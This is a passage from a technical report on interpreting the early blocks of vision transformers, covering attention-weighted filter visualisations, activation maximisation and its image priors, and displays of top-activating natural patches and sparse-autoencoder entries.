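After block 1, a channel depends on the whole image, and a single product no longer suffices. Nguyen and colleagues therefore weight the earlier views by attention. Let $\bar{A}^{\,l}_{ik}$ be the attention weight from token i to token k in block l, averaged over the heads. For token i after block 1, they multiply each patch's view by $\bar{A}^{\,1}_{ip}$ and put it back in its place in the image. They leave out the class token at this step because it has no pixels. From block 2 onwards, each picture is a weighted sum of the pictures from the block before:

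$$V^l_{i,j} = \sum_{k=0}^{196} \bar{A}^{\,l}_{ik}\, V^{l-1}_{k,j},$$

where k = 0 stands for the class token.

Writing out the sums shows what these pictures contain. A patch never moves within the picture, so its part of the picture after block l is

$$\left(V^l_{i,j}\right)_p = R^l_{ip}\, V^0_{p,j}, \qquad R^l = \bar{A}^{\,l}\,\bar{A}^{\,l-1} \cdots \bar{A}^{\,1}.$$

Every later picture is therefore the original filter view with each patch dimmed by a single factor. That factor depends on the token and the depth but is the same for all 768 filters. The filter's texture stays fixed, and only attention changes the picture from block to block.

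The extension omits most of a real block: the value and output matrices, the addition of the previous tokens, both layer normalisations and the feed-forward layer. Without the addition, a token's patch nearly vanishes from the picture if the token gives little attention to itself, although in a real block the residual stream still contains all of the original filter output.

Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found both local heads and heads that attend to most of the image in the lowest layers. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes four heads in layers 1 and 2 of a ViT with 32-pixel patches that link each token to its neighbour to the left, right, above or below. If one head adds the value on the left and another subtracts the value on the right, together they measure a horizontal difference, but their average attention shows only two equally bright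 neighbours.

### Why one filter cannot be followed through block 1

The extension gives the picture for filter 3 the same number in every block, as if channel 3 after block 1 came from channel 3 before it. To see whether it does, let $B_h$ be the product of head h's value matrix and the part of the output matrix that belongs to that head. It has 768 rows and 768 columns. Leaving out learned constants, channel j of token i after the attention layer is

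$$z'_{i,j} = z_{i,j} + \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{ik} \sum_{c=1}^{768} \mathrm{LN}(z_k)_c\,(B_h)_{cj}.$$

The innermost sum runs over all the channels, so channel 3 receives a contribution from all 768 filters. Layer normalisation mixes the channels again, because a token's mean and standard deviation depend on every channel. The feed-forward layer then combines them once more.

Attention keeps the channels separate only when $(B_h)_{cj}$ is zero for every c other than j. The pictures rely on this kind of simplification, which Nguyen and colleagues introduce explicitly later in their paper. There they analyse one attention head and set its value matrix to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their formula for the next token also requires the output matrix to be the identity and omits the residual term.

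Even identity matrices would not justify averaging the attention of several heads. Each of the 12 heads would then handle its own 64 channels, so channel 3 would depend only on the attention of head 1. The average would be correct only if all the heads had the same attention pattern.

Trained weights do not resemble the identity either. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) multiplied the full value and output matrices of a ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet. The diagonal of the product tended to be clearly negative, though less so in deeper layers, and they saw the same in ViTs of other sizes. So although the extension adds a channel's values from other patches, early attention layers may tend to subtract them.

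They used the pattern to choose starting weights for new networks, setting the product to roughly

$$0.4\,Z - 0.4\,I,$$

where I is the identity and Z contains random numbers of variance 1/d for a model with d channels. When they made the diagonal positive instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, fell from 91.4 to 89.7 per cent. In Trockman and Kolter (2026), *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, the same researchers restate the negative relation, but note that starting the value and output weights this way helped only in combination with matching query and key weights.

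The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much the other channels matter. If the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, channel j itself contributes a variance of about 0.4² = 0.16, and the others together contribute about d × 0.4²/d = 0.16. About half the variance in what the attention layer writes to a channel would then come from other channels. The formula describes starting weights chosen to imitate trained ones, so the share in a trained ViT may differ.

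For block 1, replacing the filter with effective weights on the pixels avoids the identity assumption. These weights are like the columns of $EW$ that can reveal an edge detector behind random filters. If attention and normalisation are fixed at their values for a given image, and mean subtraction is ignored, patch k contributes to channel j through head h with weights proportional to column j of $EB_h$, where $B_h$ includes the normalisation gains. Multiplying that column by the patch, pixel by pixel, gives products that sum to the contribution, up to a scale factor. This would produce one picture per head, which would still need signed colours and a random control.

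### What the pictures show across depth

Nguyen and colleagues followed filter 3 through the blocks for the class token, a background patch and two patches on a dog. They made five observations, each of which can be traced to the formula for $R^l$.

| Observation | What produces it |
|---|---|
| At high layers, the class token's picture contains enough of the object for a prediction | Large attention weights from the class token, direct or through other tokens, to object patches |
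| The dog becomes stronger with depth in the pictures for the two dog patches | Attention that concentrates on the dog over successive blocks |
| The background patch's picture also contains the object, but more weakly | Smaller attention weights from the background to the object |
| Position information remains | Position embeddings, which enter the pictures only through attention, and the fixed place of each patch |
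| The pictures for patches on the same object look alike | Similar attention from those patches, and repeated averaging |

All five observations follow from the photograph and the attention weights alone. Replacing filter 3 with a filter whose weights are all 1 would give the photograph dimmed patch by patch and allow the same observations. They describe where the network's averaged attention goes, but they do not concern filter 3.

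The pictures look alike partly because of how they are computed. From block 2 onwards, each picture is a weighted average of earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1, so the largest distance between any two pictures cannot grow. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same result for tokens under the identity assumption and use it to explain why tokens from one object form clusters.

They also measured clustering in the network's actual tokens, which is better evidence. They took 500 images from the Pascal VOC 2009 collection, each with labelled pixels and at least two objects, and grouped the tokens at each layer with a standard clustering algorithm. At higher layers, the clusters were purer, meaning that one object or the background dominated each of them, and tokens from the same object were more similar. This supports the last row of the table without relying on the pictures, though it concerns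 the later blocks more than the early ones.

### Removing patches

Nguyen and colleagues used the same method to visualise images from which they had removed random patches, only object patches (a salient drop) or only background patches (a non-salient drop). The object remained fairly visible after random removal, mostly disappeared after salient removal and stayed nearly intact after non-salient removal. They also reported that the content of removed patches seemed hard to recover in higher layers.

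None of this requires a trained filter. Part $p$ of every later picture is a multiple of $f_j \odot x_p$, so once a patch is covered with a constant fill, its part of the picture contains no trace of the original content at any depth, whatever the network does. If the fill is zero, that part is black. A real token at a covered position can still take in information from its neighbours, but that information appears in the picture at the neighbours' positions. Only the brightness of the uncovered patches can change, and attention causes those changes.

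Nguyen and colleagues examined the tokens directly by clustering them for covered images. When they set every background patch to zero, the background tokens formed a single cluster in the first layers but split into two in the higher ones. They attribute the split to the position embeddings, the only thing that distinguishes one blank patch from another before block 1. Blank patches near the object may then attend to it more and take in more of its content. In an example where they filled the background with random noise instead of zeros, the background tokens stayed in one cluster, which fits their explanation. Filter views that leave out the position term miss this effect, because they are identical for all blank patches even though the network processes those patches differently.

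## Synthesising an image that drives a unit

From block 1 onwards, attention and several nonlinear steps lie between the pixels and a unit, so no drawing of weights shows which image gives it the highest value. Activation maximisation searches for such an image. The network's weights stay fixed while a program adjusts the pixels, starting from random noise and repeating the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

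where a(x) is the unit's value for image x, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient on the right gives, for each pixel, how quickly the unit's value would rise if the pixel's value increased. For a filter output, the gradient is the filter itself at every step, so the search only recovers what the algebra already gives exactly. For an MLP neuron, the gradient changes along with the image, and the search can end at an image that beats all similar ones without being the best overall.

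Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, with few constraints to keep the images natural. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, refined it on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. They found that an unconstrained search produces noise and very fine patterns, which drive the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Most later work on the method is about suppressing these patterns.

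### Where the noise comes from

Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that move across the image in steps of several pixels, because these leave a checkerboard in the gradient. The patch embedding of a ViT is an extreme case, with steps as wide as the patch. By the chain rule, the gradient for patch p is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p} = E\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_{0,p}},$$

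which is a weighted sum of the patch-embedding filters. Each step adds such a sum to each patch separately, and nothing makes neighbouring patches meet smoothly at their borders. In a model with only 384 filters, such as DeiT-S/16, plain gradient steps can change at most half of the 768 dimensions of a patch. The rest keeps its starting noise.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) found this grid in a related experiment, reported in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They used gradient steps to change photographs slightly until a network misclassified them. For ViT-B/16, the changes formed a grid or checkerboard, which was absent or weaker for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that dividing the image into patches may cause the pattern.

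Layer normalisation can add fine detail too. Suppose the patch embedding turns an amount s of a smooth pattern and an amount d of a fine pattern into the token (10s, d), and a unit adds the two coordinates. Without normalisation, the best image of a given contrast contains ten times as much of the smooth pattern. If the network first divides the token by its length, the unit's value becomes

$$\frac{10s + d}{\sqrt{100s^2 + d^2}},$$

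which is largest when d = 10s. The best image now contains ten times as much of the fine pattern. A real ViT also subtracts the mean and adds position embeddings, but the example shows how a search can end at fine texture even when the weights respond far more strongly to smooth content.

### A recipe for vision transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues adapted the method to ViTs and applied it to 38 models. Their main example is ViT-B/16, where the target is usually one MLP neuron, read after GELU and summed over all patches. With the sign of the last term corrected, they look for

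$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8}\left[\,\sum_{p=1}^{196} a_{p,j}\big(T_k(x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(T_k(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $a_{p,j}$ is the value of neuron j at patch p, and $T_1$ to $T_8$ are eight random alterations of the same image. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The printed formula has a plus sign in front of λ, which would reward noise in a maximisation, but the text describes the term as a penalty. The plus sign would be correct if the program minimised the penalty minus the neuron's response, which is equivalent to maximising the response minus the penalty.

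| Part | Setting | What it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation penalty | λ = 0.00005 | Differences between adjacent pixels, including some genuine fine edges |
| Jitter | Random shift of up to 32 pixels in each direction | Patterns that work only at one alignment with the patch grid |
| Colour shift | Random scaling by 0.37 to 2.72, and a random offset of up to 1 for red, green and blue | Reliance on one exact tint or contrast |
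| Added noise | Standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0 | Delicate patterns that a small disturbance would destroy |
| Batch of 8 | Eight altered copies per step | Steps that suit only one random alteration |

The program draws new alterations at each of 400 steps. The Adam optimiser makes the updates, with a step size that falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve. Each image takes at most 90 seconds on one graphics card.

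Jitter is important for a ViT because it changes how the image lines up with the patch grid. With patches of 16 pixels, shifts of up to 32 pixels cover every possible alignment, so a pattern that grows at a patch border in one step lies inside a patch in another. The colour shift is a drawback in the early layers, where many units respond to colour. It produces an image with colours that work under many tints, which may not include the exact hue that activates the unit most strongly.

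Ghiasi and colleagues call the added noise "Gaussian smoothing", although it does not blur the image. It smooths the unit's response instead. Suppose that moving the image a distance t in some direction makes the response ripple as cos(ωt). Averaging over noise of standard deviation σ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\omega(t+\varepsilon))\big] = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\cos(\omega t).$$

At σ = 0.5, a ripple with a period of 1 shrinks to less than 1 per cent of its height, while one with a period of 4 keeps about 73 per cent. The search therefore begins by following broad trends and takes in the finer ones as the noise fades. (Their main text gives a standard deviation of 1. The falling schedule comes from the appendix, which lists the settings they used.)

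An actual blur can follow a similar schedule. *Representation in Vision Transformers and Attentionless Models*, an informal web page by Badger, describes a search for images of whole classes in ViT-B/32. The search blurs the image after every step, reducing the blur width from 2.4 pixels to 0, and adds jitter after about 200 steps.

### One patch, all patches or the class token

An MLP neuron has a different value at each patch and at the class token, so three kinds of image can be synthesised for the same neuron. Ottlik compared them in DeiT-S/16. His informal slides include few measurements but contain the most direct comparison of targets in early blocks.

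When he maximised a block 1 neuron at one patch, the image had a small "ball" at that patch and a general texture everywhere else. The ball was a plain colour for some neurons and a texture for others. Choosing another patch moved the ball there and sometimes changed its content. The background varied less. He describes general textures and neon-like patterns, without a ball, when the target was the class token.

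The architecture suggests why. Before the first feed-forward layer, a patch's own pixels reach its token directly through the residual stream, while other patches reach it only through attention. Each attention head computes a weighted average of values, which is highest when every patch contributes the same favourable value, so repeating one texture across the image is a good way to drive the unit. The class token has no pixels of its own, so the image reaches it only through attention.

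The search can also produce part of the background. Ottlik adjusted waves that span the whole image instead of separate pixels. If the optimiser rescales each wave's update separately, as Adam does, even a purely local gradient can change the whole picture. A prominent background therefore doesn't prove that distant patches matter much to the neuron.

Maximising the sum over all patches gives one image per neuron, and Ottlik found it often, but not always, a good summary of the single-patch images. A simplified neuron shows how the two can disagree. Let $u_p$ run from −1 for a dark patch to 1 for a light one, and let the neuron's input before GELU be

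$$h_p = u_p - 0.6\,m_p,$$

where $m_p$ is the average of $u$ over the other 195 patches. For a single patch, the best image is a light patch on a dark background, with $h_p$ = 1.6. Summed over all patches, the input is 0.4 times the sum of all $u_p$, so the best image is light everywhere. At each patch $h_p$ is then only 0.4, a quarter of the single-patch maximum, and the image gives no hint that a dark surround helps. GELU makes the real sum nonlinear, so the best all-patch image may be more varied than this one.

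The all-patch target also favours repetition. If a neuron responds to a single vertical edge, an image with an edge in every patch gives the largest sum, and those edges look like stripes. The image alone therefore can't show whether the neuron detects an edge or a striped texture. The same problem arises with sparse-autoencoder entries. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that in early layers these entries are often active at only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. An all-patch image for such an entry would repeat a pattern that rarely repeats in photographs.

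A second informal page by Badger, *Transformer and Mixer Features*, gives independent evidence that early responses centre on a unit's own patch. For ViT-B/32, Badger maximised single coordinates of the feed-forward layers' output, which has 768 per token. These coordinates are closer to what this report calls channels than to MLP neurons. The resulting patterns generally lay in the region of the chosen patch. When he maximised all the coordinates of one early token together, a bright yellow square appeared at its position.

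He ran the same procedure on an MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes patches with a feed-forward layer instead of attention. The pattern in a single-patch image typically filled the whole picture or a region away from the chosen patch. In block 4, some images showed no sign of which patch they belonged to. The search can produce spread-out images when the network mixes patches strongly, so the local patterns in the ViT are not merely a product of the method.

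### What early blocks yield

Ottlik, who numbered blocks from 0, generated several thousand images for the first five feed-forward layers of DeiT-S/16. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised residual-stream channels, combined over all tokens, in layers 1 to 5 of ViT-B/16. Their layer numbers probably match the block numbers used here, because they read the channels from a list of hidden states in which, by the usual software convention, entry 0 is the patch-embedding output.

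| Block | Ottlik: MLP neurons of DeiT-S/16 | Zhu and Cangelosi: channels of ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly solid colours, plain and oriented textures, neon patterns | Fine dots, lines and stripes |
| 2 | Solid colours, clearer oriented, dotted and hatched textures | Fine dots, lines and stripes |
| 3 | Complex textures, clear hatching, first face-like patterns | More structured groupings |
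| 4 | Clearer faces, many eyes, textures like scales or webs | More structured groupings |
| 5 | No description | Complex patterns organised across the image |

Ghiasi and colleagues describe a similar progression in ViT-B/32, from edges and textures in early blocks to parts and then whole objects. The three accounts give the same order despite different models, units and search settings, but they are less reliable on where each change happens. Ottlik labelled the images by himself and put question marks after several labels. He first identified faces in block 3, where Zhu and Cangelosi report only structured groupings.

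The summed objective may explain some of the texture, since it rewards repetition at every depth. But it can't explain the change from one block to the next, because the objective stayed the same.

Zhu and Cangelosi link the patterns in layers 3 and 4 to relations between tokens and to position information, but their pictures don't establish this. A structured pattern could also come from ordinary edges and colours combined within a patch. Separating these explanations would require keeping the content fixed and changing its position or surroundings.

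### Queries, keys and values

Ghiasi and colleagues obtained readable images for MLP neurons but noisy ones for queries, keys and values, and the noisy images looked alike in early and deep blocks. The noise could arise because there are too many features to represent with 768 numbers, or because queries, keys and values lack a privileged basis. Without one, a single query coordinate could be an arbitrary mixture of features even if 768 dimensions were more than enough.

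In an appendix to the same paper, images synthesised for the inputs of attention layers, which also have 768 numbers, were roughly readable in early blocks but not in deeper ones. The researchers reason that early blocks have fewer features to store, which fits the crowding explanation. Arbitrary axes could also produce this trend, because mixing obscures complex features more than simple ones. For example, a mixture of two stripe patterns still looks like a texture, while a mixture of a dog and a car may look like neither.

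Neither explanation holds in its simplest form. Badger and Zhu and Cangelosi obtained recognisable patterns from units in layers only 768 units wide, whose axes the architecture does not fix. Training with Adam may favour the channel axes somewhat, and the search settings also differed, so these images do not show which cause matters more.

A cleaner test would keep the width at 3,072 and maximise random mixtures of the GELU outputs. The mixtures should look about as clear as single neurons if width makes MLP neurons readable, and worse if the axes matter. Olah and colleagues report that random directions in a convolutional network often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. That suggests the axes have some effect, but it also means that one readable image is weak evidence that a unit is special.

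For attention, it makes more sense to maximise the score between a query patch and a key patch, because that score does not depend on the choice of axes. Ottlik tried this by searching for images that make a given head at one patch attend strongly to another. The results were hard to interpret because he often could not tell which part of the image belonged to the query and which to the key.

When he used the same patch for both, some early-layer heads gave a consistent pattern at several positions. When he used different patches, the score often stayed below that of the class token or a nearby patch, even after the search. He took this as a reason to study early layers locally.

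### How the image prior shapes the result

Every constraint in these searches acts as a prior, an assumption about what images should look like. Many programs build it into the way they describe the image. They write the image as a sum of waves and multiply the coefficient of each wave by a weight w that is larger for coarse waves:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

Here z contains the numbers the search adjusts, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves. A plain gradient step changes each wave in proportion to w². If w is one divided by the frequency, a wave of frequency 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of frequency 10 for the same gradient. The best image is in principle unchanged, but a search of limited length reaches coarse patterns first.

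Without the weights, plain gradient steps on the wave coefficients change the pixels exactly as ordinary pixel steps would, apart from the overall step size. Zhu and Cangelosi say that describing the image as waves suppresses fine noise, but their printed algorithm contains no weights. Either their code includes some, or the suppression comes from the random shifts, scalings and rotations. Some of the very fine dots and lines they report for layers 1 and 2 could therefore be leftover noise. The coarser textures in Ottlik's images are less likely to be noise.

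Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, impose a stricter prior. They found that even the weighted search, when applied to a ViT's classes, produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's strength at its average over natural images and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the crests lie. The only random alterations it needs are crops and added noise.

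The MACO paper shows images for channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes. MACO's fixed wave strengths are a poor fit for early blocks, where units can respond to plain colours or stripes. A uniformly coloured image contains only the constant wave, and a regular stripe pattern contains only a few waves. Because MACO has to include all the others at their natural strength, it can show a plain colour or pure stripes in at most part of the picture. Any extra structure may come from this constraint rather than the unit.

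Fel and colleagues also used class outputs of FlexiViT to measure how the settings trade a natural look against the unit's response. FID is the distance between the synthesised images and real photographs in the features of another network, so a lower value means the images are closer to photographs.

| Setting | Class output | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 |
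| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Weighted waves with random alterations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Weighted waves without alterations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Within each method, fewer alterations gave a higher class output and a less natural image. So the image that drives the unit hardest is not the most readable one. The measurements do not cover early units, where the size of this trade-off may differ.

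A setting can change how a unit is interpreted. Olah and colleagues produced an image for unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet that contained eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images together and added a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. This term compares the images by which units respond together, regardless of position. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture, and photographs broadly confirmed this.

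The same term was less useful in the early blocks of DeiT-S/16. Ottlik found that it left the images of some block 1 neurons almost unchanged but often added black or white noise to others. In single-patch images, it changed the ball drastically. It seemed to work better in block 4. Pushing the images to differ can itself create content, so variation between them does not show that the neuron responds to several features.

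Different techniques have also led to opposite conclusions about deeper layers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a visualisation method and reported no object-related features in the higher layers of ViTs trained on ImageNet, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues found objects there.

The strongest prior among these methods uses real images directly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, rather than one that maximises activation. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the activations of the reference images and of the synthetic image, then reduces the differences between the sorted lists. A repeated pattern produces too many high activations, so the method discourages it unless the references contain it too.

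CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the intended class in 68 per cent of the images VITAL synthesised for class outputs of ViT-L/16, and in 4 per cent of MACO's. Part of this advantage comes from VITAL's references, which are photographs of the intended class. Görgün and colleagues tested inner units only in ResNet50, a convolutional network, using as references natural image crops that strongly activated the unit. For an early ViT unit, the result would likewise depend on which natural patches the experimenter chose.

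Their tests on 90 inner units of ResNet50 also show that a search may not reach a maximum. On average, weighted-wave and MACO images activated the units less than the 50 ImageNet images that drove each unit most, while VITAL images activated them slightly more. A synthesised image should therefore come with the response it produces and the response to the best natural image.

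## The natural patches that activate a unit most

The natural patches that activate a unit most all come from photographs, whereas a search over pixels can end at an image that no camera would produce. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses such patches instead of synthesised images, which it describes as less effective and, in ViTs, often harder to interpret. But a photograph contains many things besides the one the unit responds to, so the result depends on which parts of the photograph are displayed.

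### Ranking patches instead of images

A program runs a large image collection through the network and records the unit's value at every patch, excluding the class token. With 50,000 images and ViT-B/16, this gives 50,000 × 196 = 9.8 million values. The program keeps the highest values and, for each one, shows the patch, some of its surroundings, and the activation map of the image it came from.

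Ranking whole images is common and simpler than ranking patches, but it works badly for early units. Each image needs a single score, and averaging over its patches can put the images in the wrong order. Suppose a unit has the value 10 at one patch of an image and 0 at the other 195, for an average of about 0.05. An image where the unit has the value 0.1 at every patch ranks higher, although its strongest response is a hundred times weaker.

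Ranking images by their highest value corrects the order, but the viewer still has to find the right patch, which is only 256 of 50,176 pixels (about 0.5%). This is why the early dictionary entries in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* seemed uninterpretable from whole images, while their top-activating patches showed consistent patterns.

It helps to allow only one patch per image. Otherwise a single striped shirt could fill the display with nearly identical patches. For a channel, the display should also include the patches with the lowest values, because a channel can take strongly negative values, which later layers can use just as well as positive ones.

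### How much of the surroundings to show

From block 1 onwards, every patch can affect every unit, so the choice of crop size has to rest on measurements of how far the early layers actually reach. The usual measure for a head is its attention distance,

$$d = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196} A_{ij}\,\|p_i - p_j\|,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of patch i in pixels and the weights A leave out the class token. A head that attends only to its own patch has a distance of 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 14 by 14 grid has a distance of about 116 pixels, roughly half the width of the image.

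Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged this measure over 128 images and found both local and global heads in the lowest layers. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues repeated the measurement with 5,000 images in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). They found the same mixture in the two lowest layers of models trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. But ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when trained only on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images.

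Later measurements differ on which layers are the most local. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared ViT-B/16 models from six training methods, including CLIP's. In all six, the initial layers had more global heads, and the average attention distance fell around layers 3 to 6. However, *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that attention distance in a CLIP ViT increases with depth and that the lower layers are mainly local. That study used the larger ViT-L/14, so model size may explain the difference.

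The training recipe matters even when the architecture and data are fixed. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained ViTs with 8 blocks and about 2.4 million parameters on small images, each cut into an 8-by-8 grid of patches. They measured attention distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, so attention spread evenly over all patches gives about 0.42.

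With only random crops and flips, the most local head of the model trained on CIFAR-100 had an attention distance of 0.316, or about three patches. With a modern set of image alterations, the distance was 0.008, so the head attended almost entirely to its own patch. The change was traced to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Every model trained with CutMix had a head with a distance of 0.024 or less, while no model trained without it had one below 0.21. These are very small networks, but the result is a good reason not to reuse one checkpoint's crop size for another.

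A long attention distance does not by itself mean that the surroundings decide which patch ranks highest. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, its output for every token i is

$$\frac{1}{197}\sum_{k=0}^{196} v_k,$$

which does not depend on i. The head adds the same vector to every token. This can make a unit respond more strongly to one image than to another, but it can't directly favour one patch within an image. The whole image is therefore still worth showing, even for a unit with a very small peak in its activation map.

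Effective receptive fields include the paths that attention distance omits. To measure them, Raghu and colleagues took the gradient of the token at the centre of the image with respect to every pixel and averaged its absolute value over all channels and 32 images. In the lower layers, the fields were larger than those of a convolutional ResNet, but they depended strongly on the centre patch because of the residual stream. The attention layers' output, measured before it was added to the stream, depended much less on that patch.

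The spread also depends on training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that receptive fields grew from layer to layer in trained ViTs and barely grew in untrained ones. A small window is therefore a reasonable starting point for early blocks. But Raghu and colleagues averaged over all channels, so an individual channel may depend on its surroundings far more than the average channel does.

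### When a one-patch crop hides the cause

Attention distance also discards direction. Walmer and colleagues recovered it by shifting every attention map to centre the current patch, then averaging the maps over 5,000 images. Some heads attended almost only to the current patch, some to a soft neighbourhood around it and some along a row or column. Others always attended to a spot on one side of it, like the heads described in *AttentionViz*. Walmer and colleagues found these offset heads in all six models, with examples from layers 2 to 5. They argue that a ViT needs them because, unlike a convolution, it has no built-in way to test whether one feature lies directly to the left of another.

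Suppose an MLP neuron uses such a head, and its input before GELU is

$$h = u_{\text{left}} - u_{\text{own}},$$

where u is the average brightness of a patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The strongest response comes from a black patch with a white patch on its left. A display of single patches would show nothing but black squares, and the viewer would conclude that the neuron detects darkness. Yet a black patch in the middle of a black wall gives h = 0. A window of 3 by 3 patches would reveal the bright area on the left.

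Wide crops can mislead too. If a unit responds to a mottled green texture, its top patches may come from images of frogs, ferns and mossy stones. A viewer who sees wide crops may then label it a wildlife unit, mistaking the scenes around the texture for what the unit responds to.

A good display shows the patch alone, the same patch outlined in a window of 3 by 3 patches, and the whole image with its activation map. To check whether the window is large enough, a program can replace everything outside it with a plain colour and run the network again. If the response stays about the same, the window contains what the unit responds to. If the response falls, the window may be too small, or the fill may have lowered the response, so the test should be repeated with another fill.

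### What people could read from the patches

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is the largest test of such displays on ViTs. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and DINOv2's ViT-B/14. For each dictionary entry, they displayed the top images, the top patches, class labels and a "logit lens" reading, which estimates the classes that the entry would make more likely if it fed directly into the output. The class labels and logit lens mostly help with late layers.

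The researchers drew 640 displays per layer at random from dictionary entries and channels. Without knowing which kind they were looking at, the raters judged whether each display was interpretable, answering yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0), and gave a short explanation. The researchers rated displays themselves, then recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students without special knowledge of the field, who each spent about two hours rating.

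Both groups found dictionary entries more interpretable than channels at every layer. Scores were generally higher in early and late layers than in middle ones, where entries often represented things hard to put into words, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

The high scores for early layers are good evidence that people can find a common pattern in the top patches. They do not show that the pattern is the right one, because nobody had to use it to predict the response to a new patch. Channels were also expected to do worse in the comparison, because the architecture does not fix their axes and showing only the highest values hides a channel's negative side. MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, would have been a harder test but were not included.

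The researchers also sorted their 6,600 annotated entries into eleven categories. Low-level categories such as colour and line were prominent in early layers, while objects and other semantic content became more common in deeper layers. DINOv2 and CLIP showed a similar pattern.

| Category | What the top patches have in common |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape within a patch |
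| Colour | One colour, an abrupt change of colour, or another colour property |
| Texture | A repeated pattern |
| Semantic | A high-level concept, even if no single word describes it |
| Object | An identifiable thing, such as sky or a dog's nose |
| Background | Everything except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever its content |
| Miscellaneous | A clear similarity that fits no other category |
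| Polysemantic | Several groups of patches with different content |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing recognisable |

The colour and line categories overlap. A straight border between a red area and a green one is both an abrupt change of colour and a line. Two careful annotators could therefore report different shares of colour and line entries for the same layer. The researchers cross-checked their labels but acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. The polysemantic category also shows that a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee one meaning per entry.

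### A corner that has to fit the grid

A unit's label can be a poor description of its behaviour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* calls entry 5 of its layer L0 a detector for L-shaped corners, and the entry's top patches do contain them. But the entry responds only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid, and not when the grid splits the same corner between several patches.

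A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the entry needs both arms of the corner to extend 8 pixels inside one patch. The corner then occupies a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and its upper edge can start at any of 16 heights relative to the grid. It stays inside one patch at 9 of them. The same holds horizontally, so the corner fits at

$$\left(\frac{9}{16}\right)^2 \approx 32\%$$

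of all alignments. With arms of 12 pixels, the share is (5/16)², or about 10 per cent. With arms of 4 pixels, it is 66 per cent. The study does not say how long the arms must be, but unless they are very short, the entry would miss a substantial share of the corners in ordinary photographs.

The top patches don't show this, because split corners never rank high enough to be among them. They show only that when the entry responds strongly, the patch probably contains a corner. A patch may also contain a corner when the entry doesn't respond, but a viewer who sees only clean corners will naturally infer that the entry responds to every corner.

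In computer vision, a corner detector should find the same corner after the camera moves by a few pixels. This entry doesn't meet that standard, so "L-shaped corner inside one patch" would be a more accurate label. The network as a whole may still detect corners split across patches, for example by using attention to combine a horizontal edge in one patch with a vertical edge in the next, but this entry isn't evidence that it does.

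The researchers consider the entry typical of early layers, which they say mostly detect local patterns within single patches. They contrast it with an entry in L5 that responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals. They also found curve detectors in early layers and tested them with drawn curves.

### Units that respond to a position

A unit can respond to a patch solely because of its position in the image, which a crop does not show. If a unit responds to every patch in the top row, for example, its most activating patches would often show sky or ceiling, because photographs tend to have these at the top, and the unit would look like a sky detector. Averaging its activation maps over many images reveals the effect of position, because the content varies between images but the top row stays active.

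To find such entries automatically, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* computes the mutual information between position and response, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the entry is active at patch p, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the number of patches. An entry that is active equally often at every patch scores 0. One that is always active in one particular row of a 14 by 14 grid and never active elsewhere scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. The study counts an entry as a position detector if it scores above 0.05.

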